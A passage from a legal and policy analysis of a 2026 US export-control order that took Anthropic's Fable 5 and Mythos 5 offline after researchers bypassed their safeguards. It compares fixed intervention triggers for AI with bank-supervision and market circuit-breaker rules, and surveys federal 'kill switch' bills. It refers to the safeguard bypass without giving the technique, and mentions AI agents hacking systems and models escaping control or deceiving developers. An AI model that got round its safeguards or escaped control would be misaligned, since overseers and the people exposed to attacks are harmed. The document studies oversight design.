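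The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts place the calls on the same Friday as the letter, so Anthropic had less than a day to respond.

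Almost daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list or reimpose the license requirement, according to The State of AI. Customers could not use Fable 5 again until July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

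Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the main danger is that the wrong people will use a model, because officials can check 100 named organizations far more easily than hundreds of millions of customers. Semafor also reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, so they may have had a reason to restrict Mythos 5 that was unrelated to Amazon's discovery.

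### The letter and its two legal bases

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a license for something that did not require one before. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or take comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

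The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

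Neither fits the order well. The regulation applies only to listed countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so a ban limited to those countries would be easy to evade. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says public reports of what the models can do give the risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that risk to require a license worldwide.

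The statute covers kinds of technology, so it suits a worldwide control better, but it has its own procedural requirements. Four members of Congress (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, asked in their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but need not approve "is informed" letters. His answer explains how BIS normally handles these letters, but it does not settle whether a letter that also relies on the 2018 statute can skip the process the members described.

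### Is using a model from abroad an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Export law also covers a "deemed export", which is a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. For most users, the order's legality therefore depends on whether letting someone query a model counts as exporting or releasing it. There are at least three ways to argue that something was exported.

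| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Best argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can handle them | The weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who get dangerous answers | "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and users plainly receive the answers | The letter named two models, and did not identify any answers or controlled items |
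| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation | Commerce has long treated remote use of software differently |

The government's best case begins with distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by systematically questioning it. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. If enough questions can transfer an ability, keeping the weights in the United States protects only part of what export law is meant to protect. It is also plausible that the law covers some of a model's answers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks the definition of technology arguably includes answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. Banning all foreign access could then be a precaution,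 since nobody knows in advance which question will produce such an answer. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this justification depends on whether Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. He still called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it much stronger than the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

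The case against the order relies on Commerce's own earlier positions. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* weakens the distillation argument by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the translated version of source code that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code with considerable work, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

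Congress's behavior also suggests that BIS lacks the power to control remote access to American technology. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that power. Legislators would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had the power. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

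Under the existing rules, the challengers have the better argument about ordinary users, while Commerce has the better one about foreign employees who handle the weights. An order limited to those employees would have done little about Amazon's discovery, because Fable 5 would have stayed online and some of the researchers best placed to repair it might have had to stop work. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to a law written to control things that cross borders, when people abroad can use a cloud-based model without the model moving.

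### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On June 23, Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asked the judge to vacate the order, and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would pull ahead while its developers could not use the best model.

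Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It also invoked a provision of American sanctions law that protects the exchange of "informational materials". Harvard Law Review considers it at least arguable that this provision covers a model's answers. The provision limits powers under a different emergency statute, so it would have helped Legion most if the government had turned to its sanctions powers instead.

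Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court has decided whether remote use is an export or whether Commerce followed the right procedure. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her firm, Spencer Fane, published the comment as *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, and a short order might again end before a judge ruled on it.

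### How well did discretion work?

The government acted quickly, three days after the launch and on the same day it first contacted Anthropic about the problem. It also reversed itself quickly by the standards of regulation. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the two weeks it took to reach the first exemption as an achievement. If a bypass had given hostile governments the full abilities of Mythos 5, even a week of public comment would have been far too long.

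The order named two models and left Anthropic's other products alone, but it was less precise about people. Amazon's discovery would have been as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. Because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, Americans lost access too, including security teams that used the models to protect their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered when they lost access.

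Whether stopping the model was worthwhile depends on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials described the bypass as much more serious. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable, and administration sources told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's account is more detailed and other laboratories could check it, but Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back.

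Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing center. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards created an emergency, unless officials thought even a narrow gap was too dangerous in a model this capable.

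The controls ended after Anthropic improved the safeguards, which is how a temporary order should work. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power for research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the company also agreed to help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Several of these promises have little to do with repairing one bypass. Because Commerce had published no criteria for lifting the order, outsiders can't tell whether the new filter alone would have been enough to end it.

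The lack of a published test also made it hard to dispel suspicions of retaliation. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". But according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider. Neither decision was about the export order.

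There is also some evidence that officials were worried more about the technology than about the company. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, which Mayer Brown describes as a response to a government request. But OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

Anthropic had said publicly that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and after the controls ended it called for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step: BIS could publish a temporary control listing the technical thresholds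 that concern it, so that other developers would know whether their models meet them. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now know BIS has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order.

### Would a fixed trigger have stopped Fable 5?

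None of the fixed triggers already in law would have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12.

| Trigger | Did Fable 5 meet it? | When | What officials could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, California | Not public, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it | Before launch, if at all | Enforce publication and reporting duties |
| 10^25 operations, European Union | Not public, but likely | Before launch | Nothing to restrict the model until the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2 |
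| Classified hacking benchmark, June 2 executive order | No threshold was due until August 1 | August, probably | Invite Anthropic into a voluntary program |
| Critical safety incident, California | Almost certainly not | A report would have been due by June 27 | Forward the report |

California's incident trigger was not met because nobody had stolen the weights or been injured, and the model had not escaped control or deceived Anthropic. Someone had found a way around its safeguards, which California does not treat as an incident. Even if it had qualified, Anthropic could have waited until June 27 to report it, by which time American partners were already regaining access to Mythos 5.

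Compute and ability also measure the wrong thing here, because neither would have changed when Amazon found the bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training, so they have the same compute and should score similarly on a test with the filters turned off. Either measure would have identified the model as potentially dangerous before June 9. A test with the filters on might have detected the bypass, if the testers happened to try the right technique.

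A fixed trigger that required suspending a model whenever someone bypassed its safeguards would stop nearly every frontier model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, and Reddie agrees that no developer can currently meet that standard. A legislature writing such a trigger would have to distinguish serious bypasses from trivial ones.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On the first measure, Anthropic would have scored Amazon's discovery low, and the officials who spoke of a cyber weapon would have scored it high. They would still have disagreed, but using the scale would have meant comparing Fable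 5 with models already on the market. Anthropic made that comparison only after the government had ordered it to act.

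## How much evidence should an official need in a crisis, and does a trigger lower it?

An official who wants to stop a model before it does harm has to defend a forecast. The Commerce Department had to defend one after its June 2026 order against Anthropic, when critics asked how it knew the danger was real. An intervention trigger can let the official prove a past event instead. Suppose a law lets an agency suspend a model for 14 days after the model has entered another organization's computers without permission. If the developer sues, the agency has to prove that the break-in happened and that this model was responsible. It doesn't have to prove that a disaster is likely, because the legislature has already decided that a break-in justifies a short suspension.

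Proving that the triggering event happened can still be difficult, especially when the developer holds the logs. But officials can at least use the logs to settle that question, whereas they can't determine from any record how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid next month.

### Compelling, permitting and shifting the burden

A trigger can compel an official to act, permit the official to act, or make the company prove something. An American banking law, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* of the U.S. Code, has triggers that do all three. Congress passed it in 1991, after a wave of bank failures in which supervisors had often been slow to step in. It sets out how supervisors should respond as a bank's capital falls. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them.

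| Effect | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Compels | Tangible equity (capital without items such as goodwill) falls to a critical level, which regulators must set at 2 percent of assets or higher | Within 90 days, the supervisor must put the bank into receivership or document why another action would be better |
| Permits | Capital falls below the required minimum | The supervisor may restrict the bank's activities or have executives dismissed, if it finds this necessary |
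| Shifts the burden | The bank dismisses an executive on the supervisor's order | To return, the executive must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover |

Some of the law's restrictions apply without any decision by an official. A bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it below the capital minimum, and a bank already below it generally may not grow until the supervisor accepts a recovery plan. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from offering a model to new customers after a defined incident, while letting existing customers keep their access.

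A trigger that compels an official to act leaves the least room for favoritism, but it also forces an intervention after every false alarm. A trigger that only permits action lets the official ignore both false alarms and real ones. If a trigger shifts the burden of proof to the developer, it matters a great deal what the developer has to prove. A developer may never be able to prove that its model is safe, but it can prove that it has repaired the fault that caused an incident, and outsiders can check the repair.

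A presumption may also achieve less than its drafters expect. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence, and the burden of persuading the court does not move. A developer could answer a presumption of danger with an engineer's testimony, and the government would still have to prove the danger. To avoid this, Congress would have to state that the developer must persuade the court that the danger does not exist.

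### What a court would check

The evidence an official needs also depends on who decides first. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge before anything happened to a model. If an agency can issue the order itself, the developer has to sue to challenge it, and a judge then reviews the agency's decision. Federal courts are fairly lenient about an agency's findings of fact. After a formal hearing, the agency needs only "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding, even if the judge would have reached a different one.

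Courts can also be lenient about forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". An agency might benefit from this if it had studied a model for months, but it would have much less to show the court if it had written its order in an afternoon.

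Judges are stricter about what a statute means, because since *Loper Bright* they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which gave rules on AI as an example of what judges would now decide. But the ruling did not end deference to findings of fact, which makes precise triggers attractive. Suppose a statute allows a suspension after a "loss of control", and an AI agent exceeds its instructions but stops when its developer tells it to. Whether that is a loss of control is a question of law, so judges would not have to defer to the agency's view. If the statute instead refers to entering another organization's computers without permission, most of the dispute will be about facts. A House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act falls between the two. As Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill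 floated by US House lawmakers*, it defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, so a court might have to decide what "risky" means.

If Congress lets an agency define the trigger instead, a vague power to stop dangerous models might not be enough. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorization for decisions of great economic and political importance. Under a separate constitutional doctrine, Congress must also give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test has been easy to satisfy. The Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the test in 2025. A statute that names both the event and the permitted response would be easier to defend under either doctrine. State agencies face different rules, because *Loper Bright* governs only how federal courts review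 federal agencies.

### When a 30 percent chance is enough

In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 percent. A trigger can justify action well below that level. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of models are seriously dangerous, and that a trigger fires for 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those set off the trigger. So do 95 of the 950 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous once the trigger has fired is therefore

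40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30.

An official who had to prove that the model was probably dangerous would lose. But suppose that pausing a safe model costs 1, and that pausing a dangerous one saves 10 after allowing for the cost of the pause. If *p* is the chance of danger, a pause is worthwhile when

10*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9 percent.

At 30 percent, the average gain per pause is about 2.3, even though seven out of ten pauses are unnecessary. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

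| Assumptions | Chance of danger after the trigger fires | A pause is worthwhile above | Pause? | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 9% | Yes | No |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | 7% | 9% | No | No |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 67% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| The trigger fires for 2% of safe models | 68% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| The trigger fires for 30% of safe models | 12% | 9% | Yes | No |
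| Pausing a safe model costs 10 | 30% | 50% | No | No |
| Only 1% are dangerous, but a pause saves 100 | 7% | 1% | Yes | No |

The harm done by a needless pause depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm if it lasts one week and 10 if it lasts ten weeks, and failing to pause a dangerous system also does 10. A 9 percent chance of danger is then enough to justify the one-week pause, while the ten-week pause needs 50 percent. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, would be about right for the ten-week pause but far too strict for the one-week pause.

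The official can also use the short pause to collect better evidence. If a second test has the same error rates as the first trigger and its mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's, 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones will fail it. A model that fails both has about a 77 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to satisfy a civil court. The second test would add much less if the same trick could get a dangerous model past both.

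Writing "9 percent" into a statute would be a mistake, because nobody knows the real figures for AI and a developer could always argue that the starting risk was 1 percent instead of 5. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves, and that a legal limit on estimated risk would encourage companies to produce low estimates. But they think such limits can help decide which capabilities should lead to more safeguards. A legislature could likewise use rough probabilities to choose a trigger and a response, so that the official only has to prove that the triggering event happened.

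Regulators in other fields act on probabilities much smaller than 9 percent. Koessler and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year. But engineers have decades of records on how reactor parts fail, while an AI agency would have evidence from only a few developers and perhaps a few dozen serious incidents.

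### What bank supervisors learned

Bank supervisors have enough cases to estimate how well a trigger works. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund), studied the financial crisis that began in 2007. From January 2006 to March 2010, 489 of 8,494 insured banks set off the trigger by falling below the minimum capital level. About 60 percent of them (291) failed, and they accounted for 90 percent of all failures. A little over 2 percent of the banks that did not fail also set off the trigger.

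That is much better than the invented AI trigger, but partly because supervisors have to close most banks whose capital runs out, and a closed bank counts as a failure. Some of the 198 banks that survived may have done so because the law forced them to repair their finances, in which case they weren't false alarms.

The trigger was also accurate partly because it fired late. Banks that failed had fallen below the minimum a median of 107 days before failure, while examiners had given them one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before. Those ratings were weaker evidence that a bank would fail. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, only 23 percent of the FDIC-supervised banks that received them between 1980 and 1994 went on to fail. An earlier AI trigger would probably also produce more false alarms.

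Reported capital falls late because banks are slow to admit losses. Between 2008 and November 2010, about half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports. The inspectors general also found that many banks fail more abruptly than Congress expected. The law sets increasingly severe measures for three levels of capital below the minimum, on the assumption that a bank will decline through them gradually. In a sample of 108 failed banks, 42 percent reached only one of the levels. Twenty went straight from adequate capital or better to the critical level, so the milder measures had no time to work.

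The law did not clearly save money either. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that every bank that went through the process and failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it. American Banker reported in *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* that Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, conceded the process was "not effective in preventing cost" to the fund. He still valued it for treating banks consistently and closing hopeless ones promptly.

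The FDIC has also estimated what the law would have done if it had applied from 1980 to 1992. Supervisors might have closed 343 failing banks earlier, but they might also have closed 143 banks that survived. The earlier closures would have saved roughly $825 million, about 2 percent of the cost of all the failures in those years. Many of the 143 raised new capital within a year, and the threat of closure might have made them raise it sooner. Even so, the estimate suggests a modest benefit and many false alarms.

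### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without setting off the capital trigger. Its parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave those losses out of its reported capital. Many of its customers had deposits above the insured limit of $250,000, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When they did, the state regulator closed the bank. The FDIC estimated that the failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion.

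Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted in its own review that the bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had begun an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and hadn't finished it eight months later. The failure counts against both designs, because the danger didn't set off the fixed trigger, and the officials who could have used their judgment saw it and did too little.

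Federal Reserve officials told GAO that broad principles let examiners adapt to each bank, and that precise criteria would leave them little room to respond when new risks appeared. That argument is reasonable for new risks, but borrowing short-term and lending long-term is one of the oldest dangers in banking, and writing a trigger for it would not have required much foresight.

GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as interest rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials saw some merit in this but warned that the next crisis might show different signs from the last. According to GAO's online record of its recommendations, Congress had not acted by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own criteria in August.

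The FDIC made a smaller change in August 2023. If a serious concern is still open when the next examination cycle ends, examiners must now consider enforcement, and an examiner who decides against it must explain why in writing. At Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend as Silicon Valley Bank, this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019. The FDIC took enforcement action only the day before the bank closed. The trigger requires a decision but leaves the outcome to the examiner. An AI agency could have a similar duty whenever a developer leaves a serious safety finding unresolved for, say, 60 days.

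Bank supervision has since moved toward requiring more evidence. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main grounds for enforcement. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) says that an imprudent practice now qualifies only if it has already caused material harm, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) calls this the term's first binding definition. The choice of wording would matter a great deal in an AI law, because a 30 percent chance of disaster isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense but is surely a "material risk".

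### Fifteen minutes without trading

Stock exchanges use automatic measures that are much briefer. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Exchanges adopted the first version after the crash of October 1987, and the 7 percent trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020. Nobody has to prove that the fall will continue. A 15-minute halt does so little harm that even a small chance of interrupting a panic can justify it.

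However, a badly placed trigger can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The two levels were so close that investors had reason to sell quickly, before trading stopped for the day. The market closed early on two of the scheme's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the scheme.

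AI developers and regulators have no public measure that updates every second, as a share index does. Confirming that a model broke into a computer can take days. Halting a model would also harm some users, such as a hospital that relies on it, more than a delayed trade harms an investor. The closest equivalent to a trading halt might be a narrow measure, such as disconnecting a developer's agents from the internet for 48 hours while its chatbot stays online.

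### Pressure, waiting and abuse

The best argument for deciding in advance is that officials find it hard to act against a successful company before anything has gone wrong. Before the 1991 law, GAO judged in another report titled *Bank Supervision* that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases. According to the FDIC history, the economist Edward Kane suggested that supervisors have an incentive to put off a bank failure because it makes them look bad. An official whose agency had approved a popular AI model would have a similar incentive to wait.

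A trigger can also lead regulators to treat firms more equally. The 343 banks that might have been closed earlier under the 1991 law stayed open an average of 174 days past its deadline. Weighted by size, the average was 308 days, which suggests that supervisors gave large banks more time. Frontier developers are large and well connected, so their regulators may be tempted to give them more time too.

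A fixed rule can be slower than official discretion. For most of the 1980s, the OCC would not close a national bank until it had used up all its capital, under a narrow definition of insolvency that the OCC had written. State regulators could often act when a bank was merely in an "unsafe" or "unsound" condition. In the six states with the most closures, the OCC closed 38 percent of its failed banks later than the 1991 law would have allowed, while state regulators did so with 17 percent of theirs. The state regulators, who had more discretion, were quicker because the OCC's rule set the threshold too late.

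Officials may also treat a trigger that hasn't fired as a reason to do nothing. GAO found in 2011 that more than 80 percent of the banks that failed in the crisis had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average, but that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. Examiners often told the inspectors general that a bank's apparently strong earnings and capital had limited their options. Triggers don't fully explain this inaction, since supervisors had the same habit before 1991. To counter it, the banking law lets a supervisor treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were in a weaker category, after giving the bank a chance to be heard. An AI law could likewise state that the absence of a listed incident is not evidence of safety and does not limit an agency's other powers.

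A lower burden of proof also makes a power easier to abuse. Suppose six developers each have an incident that permits a suspension, and an official suspends only the one the government dislikes. The official can easily prove that the incident happened, so the developer is left to prove that the choice was retaliation. Under an "unreasonable risk" standard, the official would have had to explain why this model was more dangerous than the others. The danger of abuse is greatest when triggering events are common and the law permits action without requiring it. If the law instead required the same brief first step for all six, the official would have less opportunity to single one out, though false alarms would do more harm.

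### Limits on the power

The example suggests that the burden of proof should rise with the length of the order. An agency might suspend a model for up to 14 days by proving that the triggering event occurred, but have to show that the model is probably dangerous to extend the suspension. Federal courts do something similar with temporary restraining orders. If a judge grants one without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days, although the judge can extend it once for good cause. Without a higher burden for renewal, an official could prolong a short suspension by repeatedly issuing the same order.

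The banking law has a time limit that works in the opposite direction, because Congress was worried about inaction. If a supervisor spares a bank at the critical level, the decision lapses after 90 days and the bank goes into receivership unless the supervisor decides again to spare it. A legislature worried about both mistaken action and inaction could let a suspension expire and also require officials to give written reasons if they decline to act after the trigger has fired.

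Review has to be fast enough to affect the order. A dismissed bank executive has 10 days to petition for reinstatement, the agency then has 30 days to hold a hearing, and its decision can take another 60. The whole process can take 100 days, while the June export controls lasted only 18 and ended before any court had ruled. For a 14-day suspension, a hearing within three days and a decision within a week would be more useful. The law should also let the case continue after the order expires. Federal courts sometimes allow this when a dispute is likely to recur and ends too quickly for a court to rule, but a developer shouldn't have to depend on that exception.

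The order should state what happened, which services it covers and what the developer must do to have it lifted. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who may use them, what they would shut off and when their use is justified. An agency may need to withhold the details of a working attack, but it can usually publish the type of incident and the condition for lifting the order.

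An independent review afterward could show whether the trigger was set correctly. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the U.S. Code requires an inspector general to report within six months on why the loss occurred and how the agency supervised the bank. The Code requires no matching report when a supervisor closes a bank needlessly, so the reviews reveal missed dangers much more often than false alarms. An AI law could require a report after every suspension and after every serious incident that did not lead to a suspension.

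## How would the federal proposals of 2026 combine triggers with official power?

The most detailed federal proposal of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would use a fixed numerical trigger to determine which developers it covers, but would let the Secretary of Commerce judge when a model is too dangerous to keep running. A rival "kill switch" bill would let officials act only after one of several listed incidents. Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse if they are still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

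### Five proposals

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors modeled much of it on the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main changes, including a $50 million revenue minimum for even the basic duties and a federal system for licensing auditors. The draft apparently gave no one emergency power to stop a model. Federal and state attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions for violations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

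Days later, the Commerce Department's export order took Fable 5 offline. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, with a long section on emergency orders. LegiScan's page on the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists its referral to two House committees that day and no later action.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. In August, Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents and called for Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It does not appear to have advanced since.

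Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the terms. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

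In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, but not yet the bill itself. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power.

| Proposal | Who is covered | When the government may intervene | What it must do first | How the developer can contest it |
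|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties above $500 million | After a violation of the act (mixture, depending on the duty) | Persuade a court | Defend the lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties based on revenue and AI spending | When a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (discretionary) | Make a preliminary determination, and a written finding for a longer order | Agency hearing, then a federal court once there is a final order |
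| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | More than $100 million of compute and at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | When "a covered incident has occurred" (mixture) | Consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
| Senate draft (no text) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | When it judges a model unsafe (discretionary) | Under negotiation | Federal court |
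| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier models | When models "pose a serious and immediate danger" (discretionary) | Bill text to come | Bill text to come |

### Spending as a coverage trigger

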